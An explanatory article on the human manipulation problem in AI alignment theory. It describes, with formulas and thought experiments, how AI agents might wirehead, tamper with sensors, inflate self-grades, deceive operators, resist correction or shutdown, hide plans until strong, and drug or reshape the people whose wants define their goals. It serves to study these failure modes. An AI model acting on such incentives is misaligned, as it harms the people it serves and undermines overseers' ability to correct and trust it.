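# The Human Manipulation Problem for Observation-Utility Agents

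## Reward-maximising agents, wireheading and the observation-utility design

The human manipulation problem arises when an artificial agent's goal depends on what a person wants. If the agent can change the person, it may score better by making them easier to please than by pleasing them as they are. An older problem is wireheading, in which an agent gains reward by taking control of the mechanism that issues it. The observation-utility agent is a redesign that prevents wireheading, within limits. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, present human manipulation as the problem that remains after this redesign.

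In this literature, an agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations in return. For example, a heating controller might set the boiler to off, low or high every 15 minutes (its action) and then read the bedroom thermometer (its observation). The ordered log of settings and readings is its interaction history, which is the only information the controller has. If the thermometer sticks, the logged temperature stays constant while the room goes cold.

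A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The controller doesn't know how the night will go, so it calculates each action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. If a warm bedroom in the morning is worth 10 and a cold one 0, a low setting with an 80% chance of warmth has an expected utility of 8. The high setting guarantees warmth but burns so much gas that the outcome is worth only 7, so the controller picks the low setting.

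### Three rules for choosing an action

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, compared three kinds of agent whose decision rules differ in a single term. The first is the reward-maximising agent. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,(r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $a$ is an action the agent could take now. The sum covers every complete history $h$ that might follow, up to a last step $m$. $P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $h$ if it takes $a$. This prediction includes the agent's own later actions as well as the observations it receives. The $r$'s are rewards, numbers that arrive from outside as part of each observation. "Arg max" means "the action with the largest total".

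The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as treating every computable combination of world and reward function as a hypothesis and initially giving simpler ones exponentially higher probability. In the formula that Demski and Garrabrant reproduce, a world that takes a program of $\ell$ bits to describe gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what a reward-maximiser would do if it were not limited by skill.

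Dewey's second rule replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\,U(h)$$

An observation-utility agent chooses its actions using a utility function $U$ that it holds at the moment of choice. $U$ takes the whole history as its input, and the agent does not need to receive a reward.

The third rule is for designers who can't write $U$ down because they don't know it, or can't put it into code:

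$$a_k = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

The inner sum runs over candidate utility functions, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability, given history $h$, that $U is the right one. Dewey called an agent of this kind a value learner. Suppose the heating controller considers two candidates: the resident likes 18°C, or the resident likes 21°C. In a history where the resident has twice turned the dial down, the first might get probability 0.9. If a night at the preferred temperature is worth 1 and any other night 0, then a night at 18°C in that history scores 0.9 and a night at 21°C scores 0.1. The designers must supply, in the words of Dewey's abstract, "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". The inner sum is a function of $h$, so a value learner is still an observation-utility agent, with a more complicated $U$. The $h$ in $P(U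 \mid h)$ is the complete future history, so the probability depends partly on evidence that the agent's own actions will have helped to produce. The mathematical proofs about learned goals rely on that dependence.

The terminology for these rules is inconsistent. The first rule is formally a case of the second, with $U(h)$ set to the sum of the rewards in $h$, and *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines reinforcement learning as this special case. Other authors use "reinforcement learning" for both rules. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) classifies Dewey's design as reinforcement learning with a "history-based" reward function, and a footnote in Demski and Garrabrant acknowledges the wider usage. By contrast, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial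 Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utilities over interaction histories and describes this as moving beyond reinforcement learning. Whichever term is used, the important distinction is whether the agent maximises a number it receives from outside or one it computes by applying a function itself.

Wyeth and Hutter also found a complication in defining $U(h)$. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history and then stop, so $U$ must also assign a value to histories that end early. One interpretation treats such an ending as the agent's death. They proved that an optimal policy still exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one on which events in the very distant future have little effect.

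In the strict sense, a reward-maximising agent follows the first rule. Engineers train many programs with rewards, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, but the resulting programs need not plan for reward.

### The reward button

Suppose the resident of the house has a bedside button that sends the controller a reward of 1 with each press, and presses it on comfortable mornings. At first, the controller's best way to get presses is to keep the bedroom comfortable. But the first rule adds up rewards regardless of their source. If the controller discovers that it can send the same signal down the wire itself, ten times a second, doing so will earn far more reward than heating the room. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, AIXI's programmers hold the button, and AIXI can get reward fairly well by working out what they want, but can get more by seizing the button.

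The term "wireheading" comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. As *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) recounts, a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which a program interferes with the measuring of its reward, from other kinds of reward hacking, in which it exploits a badly chosen measure. A better measure helps with those other kinds, but wireheading calls for a design in which the agent doesn't control its own reward signal.

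Africa and Ting also give a short proof of when controlling the signal wins. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let each later step count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, with $\gamma$ at least 0 and below 1. Assume that one action always yields a reward of 1 whatever else is going on, and that honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is less than 1. Taking the manipulating action for ever is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing one step of honest work first, and everything perfectly afterwards, is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

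$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

So even a single honest step reduces the agent's total reward. The algebra is trivial, but the result depends on assuming that the manipulation is available in every situation, works every time and brings no later penalty. These assumptions don't hold for a controller whose owner removes it after the first fake signal.

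They then built a case that does meet them. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered questions and graded their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy sat near 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Training reinforced high grades because they produced high reward, which required no planning or scheming by the model. In a comparison condition, the model still graded itself but the grade had no effect on reward. Its grades for summaries still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence. On reviews that the model had to label as positive or negative, where right and wrong are clearer, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade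 was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can inflate its score while still doing the task.

Designers could guard the button, which would make it harder to take over but wouldn't change what the agent is maximising. Demski and Garrabrant consider building the button into the agent as a sealed box, then making the box clever enough to work out what rewards people would want to give, then having the box punish any attempt to modify it. An agent that understands its situation would keep looking for a way round these measures, so the designers would have to stay ahead of it indefinitely.

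### Judging the plan with the function the agent holds now

The observation-utility design leaves the box where it is but changes how the agent uses it. The reward-maximiser predicts the number the box will output and plans to make it large. The observation-utility agent feeds its predicted futures into the current box and picks the plan with the best result.

We can return to the heating controller and assume for now that its thermometer is accurate. Over an eight-hour night, its utility function gives one point for each hour the bedroom is between 18°C and 21°C. The controller compares two plans. Plan A is to run the boiler as usual, which it predicts will keep the bedroom in that range for seven hours. Plan B is to overwrite the utility function with one that gives 100 points for every hour, whatever the temperature.

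To evaluate plan B, the controller first predicts what would happen. After the overwrite, its later self would get the maximum score whatever it did, so it would have no reason to burn gas, and the room would cool, staying in range for perhaps one hour. The controller then scores that predicted night with its present function, which is the only $U$ in the formula. Plan B gets 1 point and plan A gets 7, so the controller chooses plan A. The 800 points that the new function would award don't enter the calculation. A reward-maximiser that took its rewards from the same module would have compared 7 with 800 and chosen plan B.

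Demski describes one agent as maximising "the function in the module", whichever function that turns out to be, and the other as maximising the function itself. A shopper told to buy whatever is on the list can make the job easier by crossing things off, but doing so wouldn't help a shopper told to buy milk and eggs. Philosophers call this the difference between mentioning an expression and using it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest in a footnote that the whole family of problems may be a confusion of the two, though they add that this diagnosis doesn't obviously lead to a solution.

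The informal argument depends on two unstated conditions, which Everitt and colleagues identified by proving theorems about three agents that can rewrite themselves at will.

The first, the hedonistic agent, scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will hold at that moment. Its best policy is to install a function that always returns the maximum. The second, the ignorant agent, uses its present function but predicts its later actions as if no rewrite could affect them. It therefore rates rewriting itself and leaving itself alone as equal, and may damage its own code by accident. The third, the realistic agent, uses its present function and also predicts how a rewritten self would behave. If it starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it acts as well, by the original function's standard, as the original would have. In the paper's example, a chess program finds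 a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1 permanently. A hedonistic program types the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because a self with that function would stop trying to win.

Dewey's second rule describes the realistic agent, provided that $P$ correctly predicts the agent's own later behaviour. This is a strong condition. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions change its own code and how, and the authors leave learning this from experience to future work. The guarantee also covers only the situations that the agent's actual choices lead to.

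However, an agent that protects its present utility function protects it from everyone, including its designers, so if they got $U$ wrong and want to correct it, the realistic agent has a reason to resist. A similar problem arises if the designers implement learning by periodically replacing $U$, because the agent does best by its current $U$ if it turns itself into an agent that no longer learns. Dewey's third rule avoids this second problem because its inner sum is one fixed function throughout and only the evidence changes.

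### Tampering with the sensors

Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem shows the chess program won't change its utility function, but doesn't establish whether the program will change the input that function receives.

Suppose the bedroom thermometer hangs just above a lamp that the controller can switch on, and the utility function counts hours in which the *reading* is between 18°C and 21°C. Running the lamp for ten minutes raises the reading as much as running the boiler for an hour, and costs much less. The controller evaluates both plans with its fixed utility function, as Dewey's second rule requires, and chooses the lamp. The log then shows temperatures within the range even though the room is freezing.

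A mild version of this has already happened. Africa and Ting cite 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

Ring and Orseau gave the general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper from the same 2011 conference as Dewey's. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that applies a function $d$ to every observation. If the world sends $o'$, the agent receives $d(o')$. The agent writes $d$ as part of its action, but at the start $d$ changes nothing. They then asked which kinds of agent would reprogram the box.

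The reward-maximiser uses the box, since its reward is part of its observation and the box lets it set that part to 1 for ever. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes $1/(2-\bar r)$. This threshold is about 91% for an agent that expects 0.9 and about 67% for one that expects 0.5.

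Their second agent, which matters more here, receives no reward signal. Its utility function returns 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, but it uses the box as well. Reaching the goal one step sooner doubles its value, so if the real goal takes ten steps and a convincing fake takes three, the agent will choose the fake when the fake's chance of working exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. An agent that seeks correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself observations that are easy to predict. Only an agent built to seek new knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing new from observations it has faked. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something stricter, but the argument about the goal-seeker is only a few lines long and hard to fault.

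So evaluating plans with the present utility function isn't enough by itself. But Ring and Orseau made the goal-seeker's utility depend only on observations, while Dewey's $U$ depends on the whole interaction history, including actions. His answer to sensor tampering relies on this difference. If the agent interferes with its sensors, the history will contain traces of the interference, and a well-designed $U$ will no longer count the readings as good evidence about the world. The tampered history then gets a low score, and because the agent foresees this, it leaves the sensors alone.

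This also clears up a misleading feature of the name. An observation-utility agent need not care about observations. Observations are what $U$ has to work with, in the way that a doctor works with test results while caring about the patient. One way to build such a function is

$$U(h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\,V(s)$$

where $s$ is a possible state of the world, $V(s)$ is how good that state is, and $P(s \mid h)$ is how likely the history makes it. For the controller, $s$ is the true temperature of the bedroom through the night. A history that reads "boiler off, lamp on, thermometer 20°C" makes a warm room improbable, so it scores low even though the reading is ideal.

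Dewey's reply shows that sensor tampering isn't built into the design, but designers still have to write a $U$ that can't be fooled. Everitt and Hutter prove in the 2019 paper that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably achieves the task. Their proof uses a function that gives reward only as long as the history shows the agent following exactly that policy. In their toy world, an agent earns reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can tape pictures of diamonds over its own camera. The tamper-proof function rewards one step up, one step right, then standing still. They point out that anyone who could write such a function would find it easier to program the behaviour directly. A useful $U$ has to detect both success and tampering by any method, including methods the designers never thought of.

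In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes leaving part of that job to the agent. A capable agent has to model its surroundings anyway to predict what it will observe, and Hibbard would define utility over the contents of that model instead of over the raw history. A controller with a decent model of the house represents the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading as separate quantities, and predicts that the lamp will change only the reading. If its utility depends on the room's temperature, it has no reason to use the lamp, even if nobody has listed lamps as a hazard. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives its user perfectly pleasant delusions: a reward-maximiser would plug itself in, but an agent whose utility depends on the state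 of the world would not.

The agent's model may be wrong. Hibbard argues in his 2013 note that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways before self-delusion becomes a concern, for example by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair point about models that predict badly, but Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper shows how a model can predict very well and still be useless to the utility function. The utility function has to interpret the model's internal state, and a learned model's states aren't labelled. One model might represent "90% likely to be warm" as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for the first model would then push the agent in exactly the wrong direction. A neural network's internal state is harder to interpret than two swapped numbers.

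The model must also keep track of the thing that matters. Training it purely to predict observations encourages this only if some possible future observation would reveal that thing. In the diamond world, the agent can clear the pictures off its camera and see the real diamonds again, so a good predictor keeps track of the real ones. If the lamp stayed on for ever and nobody ever checked the room, the true temperature would not affect any future reading, and the model could stop tracking it without becoming less accurate.

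The same paper points out that a model built from the history can't contain more information than the history does, so any task that a utility function over the model can capture, some function over the raw history can capture too. Hibbard's proposal is therefore best read as a practical way of writing the $U$ that Dewey asks for. It assumes that designers can find the right quantity inside the agent's model and attach utility to it, rather than that they can foresee every trick.

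Choosing the right quantity in the model seems achievable when the goal concerns the temperature of a bedroom. It is much harder for a goal like making people happy, which Everitt and Hutter (2016) give as an example of something too vague to specify by hand. Dewey's third rule is meant for such goals. The designers leave $U$ open and let the agent learn it from evidence. This evidence is an input like any other, and Everitt and Hutter warn that value learners, at least in their most straightforward versions, may have a reason to alter it so that it points towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. When the evidence is what a person says and does, the agent can alter it by changing the person.

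## Thought experiments: why the agent gains by changing the human

### The drug

Demski and Garrabrant state the human manipulation problem using the example of a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. Suppose an observation-utility agent is meant to give people what they want, and already knows who they are and what they want. Ordinary wants are hard to satisfy because people want good health, interesting work and the affection of particular other people, and some want things that others want to prevent. If the agent scores futures by how well people's wants are satisfied, it may do better by giving them the drug and keeping them supplied than by trying to satisfy their original wants.

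The agent evaluates the drug plan with its current utility function, which is the step that prevents wireheading, and the plan still gets a high score. The agent has made no error about people and has not changed its utility function.

Demski and Garrabrant credit the problem to two earlier works, though the closest passages in them differ from the drug example. One is *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper about building AI systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them. In its example, designers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans and leave it to find out what produces satisfaction. They assume that if the agent does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. Even so, the agent would resist any attempt to switch it off. Its uncertainty about its goal would give it a reason to learn whether opiates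 or stimulants satisfy people more, but would not make drugging people a bad plan.

The other credited work is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way it can do this is to give helpful answers, be good company and make money. Once it is clever enough, it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the idea until it is.

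Rules against particular methods don't help much. According to a summary by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Bostrom's book also describes an AI that is given the goal "make us smile" and paralyses people's faces. If the designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

The drug example shows that an agent that aims to give people what they want can change what they want. A designer might propose this aim in place of a feeling or an expression, since happiness, satisfaction and smiling are all poor summaries of what people care about.

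Soares (2015) gives the closest early statement of that point in *The Value Learning Problem*, a separate technical report. Soares describes a system that models its operator, infers the operator's preferences from that model and rates outcomes by those preferences. If the system knows that its ratings depend on the operator, and some of its actions affect the operator, it may give high ratings to actions that make the operator's preferences easier to fulfil.

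*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a similar example, in which an agent earns rewards for work that helps a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the rewards keep coming whether it helps or not. Hibbard traces the worry back to Hutter, who in 2005 discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who give it rewards. Hibbard's first proposal for ethical AI, from 2001, had the same fault. The AI would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and would treat it as reward. Hibbard later acknowledged that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. Soares thinks that, instead of altering people, it would more likely build large numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off its happiness recogniser.

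Hibbard's book also covers ways the agent could change which people count. Suppose the agent maximises the average rating, from 0 to 1, that people give their lives. It could raise the average by creating new people who are easy to please. If the dead drop out of the average, it could also gain from deaths. For example, if one person rates their life 0.9 and another 0.3, the average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.9 if the second person dies. Hibbard therefore fixes the list of people when the agent starts planning and counts anyone who dies as a 0.

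### Reporter, source of evidence, person to satisfy

An agent's calculations can include a person in several ways, and in each the agent gains something different by manipulating the person. The heating controller from the previous section illustrates them.

Suppose the controller's thermometer breaks, and each morning it asks the resident whether the bedroom stayed warm. The resident now does the thermometer's job, and the controller gains if it can get a "yes" without warming the room. It might persuade a resident who woke up shivering that the cause was a fever. In a more serious case from Soares, an operator's friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the savings on improving the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the reports may prefer what they see in the second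 case. The operator still wants the friend to be safe, and the deception has changed only the operator's beliefs.

Now suppose the controller is a value learner that doesn't know whether the resident prefers 18°C or 21°C, and treats the resident's answers as evidence about its goal. The boiler can hold 18°C every night but can reach 21°C only every other night, and a night at the preferred temperature is worth 1. If the resident's unprompted answers put a probability of 0.9 on 21°C, the controller does best to alternate between 21°C, which has an expected value of 0.9, and 18°C, which has an expected value of 0.1, for an average of 0.5 a night. If it first asks whether the resident really wants to waste so much gas, and the resident says that 18°C is fine, it may end up with a probability of 0.9 on 18°C and expect 0.9 a night, even though the resident still prefers 21°C and is now cold every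 night. This works only if the controller treats a coaxed answer as equally good evidence, and a better rule for weighing answers would reduce the gain.

Demski and Garrabrant compare an advanced AI's position to that of someone helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if the helper sets up the questions the right way. Soares adds that designers can't just forbid the system to affect its operator, because any question affects the operator somehow. Asking for a judgement can even make that judgement unreliable. For example, a powerful system that searches for persuasive moral arguments may find one that is invalid but extremely convincing. If it showed the operator this argument and asked whether it was valid, the answer would be worthless, because the operator would already have been exposed to the argument.

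Finally, the controller may be meant to satisfy the resident's wants. It could lower the bedroom temperature by a quarter of a degree a week until the resident got used to 18°C. When asked, the resident would then say, truthfully and without coaching, that 18°C is comfortable.

It is debatable whether this last scheme counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes for defining manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The controller has an incentive and acts covertly, but the resident may be no worse off and has a smaller gas bill. The thought experiments mostly establish incentives, and they use drugs and electrodes so that the harm is not in dispute.

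Better information removes the first two incentives but leaves the last one. A controller with a perfect view of the bedroom doesn't need the resident's reports, and one that knows exactly what the resident likes gains nothing from coaxing an answer. But if the controller's goal is to satisfy whatever the resident ends up liking, understanding the resident perfectly only makes it better at choosing which preferences to produce.

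Arbital's *User maximization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a way to spot the fault in a formula. Suppose an AI chooses the policy $p$ that makes it most likely to carry out its user's instructions. Its designers could mean either of two things:

$$\max_p P(\text{AI carries out } I_0 \mid p) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_p P(\text{AI carries out } I(p) \mid p)$$

On the left, the instructions $I_0$ are fixed, so the AI can raise the probability only by getting better at following them. On the right, the instructions $I(p)$ depend on the AI's own policy, so it can also raise the probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. For example, an assistant with a 70% chance of successfully catering a wedding might have a 99% chance of successfully providing a plate of sandwiches, so it gains by talking the couple into sandwiches.

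### Goals that do not mention people

An agent whose utility function counts only the diamonds in a vault has no reason of this kind to change anyone. Changing what a person wants doesn't add a diamond to the vault or alter what counts as one.

The diamond agent may still manipulate people as a means to getting diamonds. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if any step towards a goal involves an AI's users or programmers, the AI by default has a reason to influence them. The diamond agent might flatter a guard into opening the vault. It also has a reason to mislead its programmers if they meant it to collect rubies, because it gets more diamonds when they believe it is already collecting rubies and leave it alone.

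Soares and colleagues prove a small theorem about this kind of manipulation. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and then it acts again. If they press the button, the agent shuts down and receives a fixed payoff $c$. If they don't, it gets what its ordinary goal yields: $v$ after an honest first action, or $v - \chi$ after a first action that spends some effort on dissuading the programmers from pressing. Let $q$ be the chance that they leave the button alone after the honest action, and $q + \delta$ the chance after the manipulative one. The expected gain from manipulation is

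$$\delta\,(v - \chi - c) - q\,\chi$$

The first term is the extra chance of carrying on multiplied by the value of carrying on. The second is the effort wasted when the programmers wouldn't have pressed the button anyway. With the invented numbers $v = 60$, $\chi = 5$, $q = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $c = 0$, the gain is 22 − 2.5 = 19.5, so the agent manipulates.

Raising the shutdown payoff above 48.75 would make this manipulation unprofitable. But a second theorem shows that when the payoff is too high, the agent has a reason to cause the shutdown, if necessary by doing something harmful enough to make the programmers press the button. In the paper's simple model, designers can avoid both results by setting $c$ equal to the most the agent could earn if it kept running.

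This calculation doesn't include what the programmers want. They matter to the agent because they control a button, and it would lose interest in them if they lost that control. But an agent whose goal is to satisfy people can't lose interest in them, so it would still have a reason to change them even if the button became irrelevant.

Soares and colleagues also consider penalising the agent for deception and manipulation. They expect an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers to look for strange ways to do so that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a bad fix for a toaster that burns the bread, which is to add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would prefer an agent that never has the incentive to mislead, because running a search for ways to harm its makers is dangerous even if they expect the search to fail.

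### One example with numbers

The following numbers are invented. An agent looks after a woman called Ruth, who wants to qualify as a nurse, see more of her sister and keep up her garden. A box measures how satisfied Ruth is, from 0 to 100, and sends that number to the agent as a reward. The agent considers three plans: serve Ruth as well as it can, seize the box and set it to 100, or give Ruth the drug that makes her want only the drug.

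Three versions of the agent score these plans differently. The reward-maximiser predicts the number that the box will send. The other two are observation-utility agents and ignore the box. Let $S(w, h)$ be how far the events in history $h$ satisfy a set of wants $w$, again from 0 to 100. The "later-wants" agent uses the wants Ruth has at the end of the history, and the "present-wants" agent uses the wants she has today:

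$$U_{\text{later}}(h) = S(w_{\text{end}}(h),\, h) \qquad\qquad U_{\text{present}}(h) = S(w_{\text{today}},\, h)$$

| Plan | Reward-maximiser | Later-wants agent | Present-wants agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Ruth | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Seize the reward box | **100** | 10 | 10 |
| Drug Ruth | 99 | **99** | 5 |

Every agent rates serving Ruth at 60, because some of what she wants is out of reach. The reward-maximiser prefers to seize the box, but drugging Ruth is a close second, so it would drug her if the designers protected the box.

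Seizing the box is a poor plan for the later-wants agent. The agent would spend its time guarding the box while Ruth's studies and garden went to ruin, and a reading of 100 adds nothing to $U_{\text{later}}$. This is the protection the observation-utility design promises. The drug plan scores 99, because in that history Ruth ends up wanting only the drug and has plenty of it.

The agent's current function ruled out seizing the box, but it doesn't rule out the drug. $U_{\text{later}}$ has always required looking up Ruth's final wants and checking whether she got them. The drug leaves that function unchanged but alters what the agent finds when it looks them up. On these numbers, Ruth is slightly worse off by her present standards with the redesigned agent, which drugs her (5), than with the reward-maximiser, which would have neglected her (10).

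The result also depends on how capable the agent is. If an attempt to drug Ruth succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt scores 0, the later-wants agent prefers the drug only when $99p > 60$, or when $p$ is above about 61%. An agent less likely to succeed than that would serve her, even with the same utility function. Anyone testing it at that stage would see a helpful agent, as the sponsor does in Bostrom's story.

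The present-wants agent gives the drug plan 5 and serves Ruth. This is essentially Hibbard's remedy for the brain surgery case. His agent has a detailed model of each person. To evaluate a possible future, the model of the person as they are today explores a simulation of that future and rates it from 0 to 1. Because the rater is a model of today's person, changing the future person can't raise the rating directly. But the rater sees only a short stretch at the end of the simulated future, so, as in the reporter problem, a future that looks better than it is could still get too high a rating.

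The remedy prevents the drug plan, but it also stops the agent from following a legitimate change of mind. Suppose that after two years on the wards, Ruth thinks it over and decides, without pressure from anyone, to leave nursing and join her sister's bakery. An agent that still uses her wants from two years ago might score the bakery at 20 and nursing at 60, and go on enrolling her in nursing courses. If it had foreseen the change, it would also have had a reason to manipulate her to prevent it, perhaps by keeping her away from the bakery.

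Hibbard accepts the general point. He writes that people's values will evolve, and that they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old ones, just as nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. His agent therefore relearns people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. This relearning is part of the agent's definition, so the agent can't choose to skip it. However, Ruth's wants determine the next utility function, and the agent can influence Ruth. An agent that plans beyond the next update could still gain, by its present utility function, from stopping her wants from changing before that update.

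A designer also can't solve the problem by having the agent judge everything with its present estimate of the goal. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, explains why with the example of a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone thinks its customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can find out which. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.05. By the drone's present estimate, going to either place is worth 0.5, so finding out first is worth only 0.45 and the drone doesn't do it. The drone sees the benefit only if it scores the delivery with the probabilities it will have *after* finding out, which gives 0.95. A value learner therefore has to judge plans by what it will later believe about its goal.

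This is harmless for the drone, which can't move the customer by looking up an address. It is riskier when the later evidence comes from people the agent can influence. The post's test is to imagine giving the AI a "magic button" that rewrites people's brains, and to ask whether the AI would expect to gain from pressing it. Only the later-wants agent would. The post's remedy is to have the agent plan with a model in which its actions don't affect how its values are updated, even though they really do. The post admits that this looks like "a sort of weird doublethink".

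### Comparison with wireheading and sensor tampering

| | Wireheading | Sensor tampering | Human manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent alters | The reward signal or the device that issues it | The observations it receives | A person's beliefs, answers or wants |
| What judges the plan | For a reward-maximiser, the total reward it expects | The present utility function | The present utility function, which refers to the person |
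| Does the plan score badly? | No; it would under a present utility function that ignores the reward signal | Only if the function looks past the readings to the state of the world | Not if the function counts the altered beliefs, answers or wants |
| Available fix | Judge plans with the present utility function | Define utility over the agent's model of the world | No general fix; judging by present wants blocks the drug but also ignores real changes of mind |
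| Who suffers | Whoever needed the task done | Whoever needed the task done or relied on the readings | The person the agent is supposed to serve |

The difference in the last row affects how likely anyone is to notice the problem. A resident whose controller has made its thermometer read wrong wakes up cold and can complain, but someone on the drug has no complaint. A designer who surveyed the agent's users would find them very satisfied.

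The fix for sensor tampering can also give a system a goal that is partly about people. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers a system that learns from labelled examples what it is to build a bridge. Its designers have it look for bridge-building in its model of the world, so it gains nothing by playing a video of a bridge to its own camera. The system might still learn that "building a bridge" means whatever situations people recorded and labelled as bridge-building during training, which would make its goal partly about the people who did the labelling. This reading fits the training examples at least as well as the intended one, and no extra example can rule it out, since nobody can label the same example both a success and a failure.

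### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski distinguishes an easy and a hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is to stop an agent from hacking its reward system when its designers already have a utility function they could build into the agent. Observation-utility agents solve this problem. The hard problem arises when the designers have no such function because the goal is to satisfy a human. The agent then needs some definition of how much the human likes a plan, and Demski observes that such definitions are usually open to manipulation. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, the easy problem is reward function tampering and the hard one is feedback tampering.

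Sensor tampering doesn't fall clearly under either heading. Demski suggests splitting it the same way, into an easy part, handled by defining utility over a world model, and a hard part, which remains because no agent's world model is perfect.

The easy problem was easy because a single design change made a whole series of patches unnecessary. Demski sees no obvious change that would do the same for the hard problem. One candidate is the approval-directed agent, which takes the single action a human would most approve of and doesn't plan towards a future in which humans are pleased. The human's judgement replaces the utility function. If asked today, Ruth would not approve of the drug. But designers would have to trust a learned model of what Ruth approves of, and an agent that doesn't plan ahead may be much less useful than one that does.

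Some alignment researchers think this whole framing is mistaken. They argue that skilful training with human feedback can give an AI good values directly, so that it has no reason to maximise a measure of anyone's approval. Demski answers that designers still need to know what they are training for. They might train an AI on many examples of not tampering with its own reward circuitry and never notice that none of the examples were about not manipulating people.

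### Whether manipulation is a kind of wireheading

Hibbard calls the brain surgery case another form of wireheading, and Demski's terminology implies the same. In a 2013 note, however, Hibbard points out that an agent without a reward signal has no exact counterpart to the wire in the rat's brain.

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offers a definition that helps to decide the question. He imagines an AI tasked with raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer, or threatens the people who decide its reward. It doesn't clearly wirehead if it fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, although nobody wanted that either. Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads when it takes control of a narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. The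 domes take control of such a channel, the barometers, while the carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere that the barometers measure.

By this definition, corrupting a person's reports or answers is wireheading applied to the human. The resident's "yes" is supposed to measure the warmth of the room, and their stated preference is supposed to measure what they like, but neither does once the controller has interfered. Threatening the judges, which Armstrong counts as wireheading, is another example.

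Changing what a person wants is different, because no measurement fails. The later-wants agent has the goal of satisfying Ruth's final wants, and after the drug it does satisfy them. This is closer to the carbon dioxide case, because the agent has achieved its stated goal in a way that shows the goal was wrong. A designer could reply that satisfying Ruth's wants was only ever a proxy for her life going well. On that view, her wants did serve as a measurement of how well her life was going, and the drug made that measurement unreliable.

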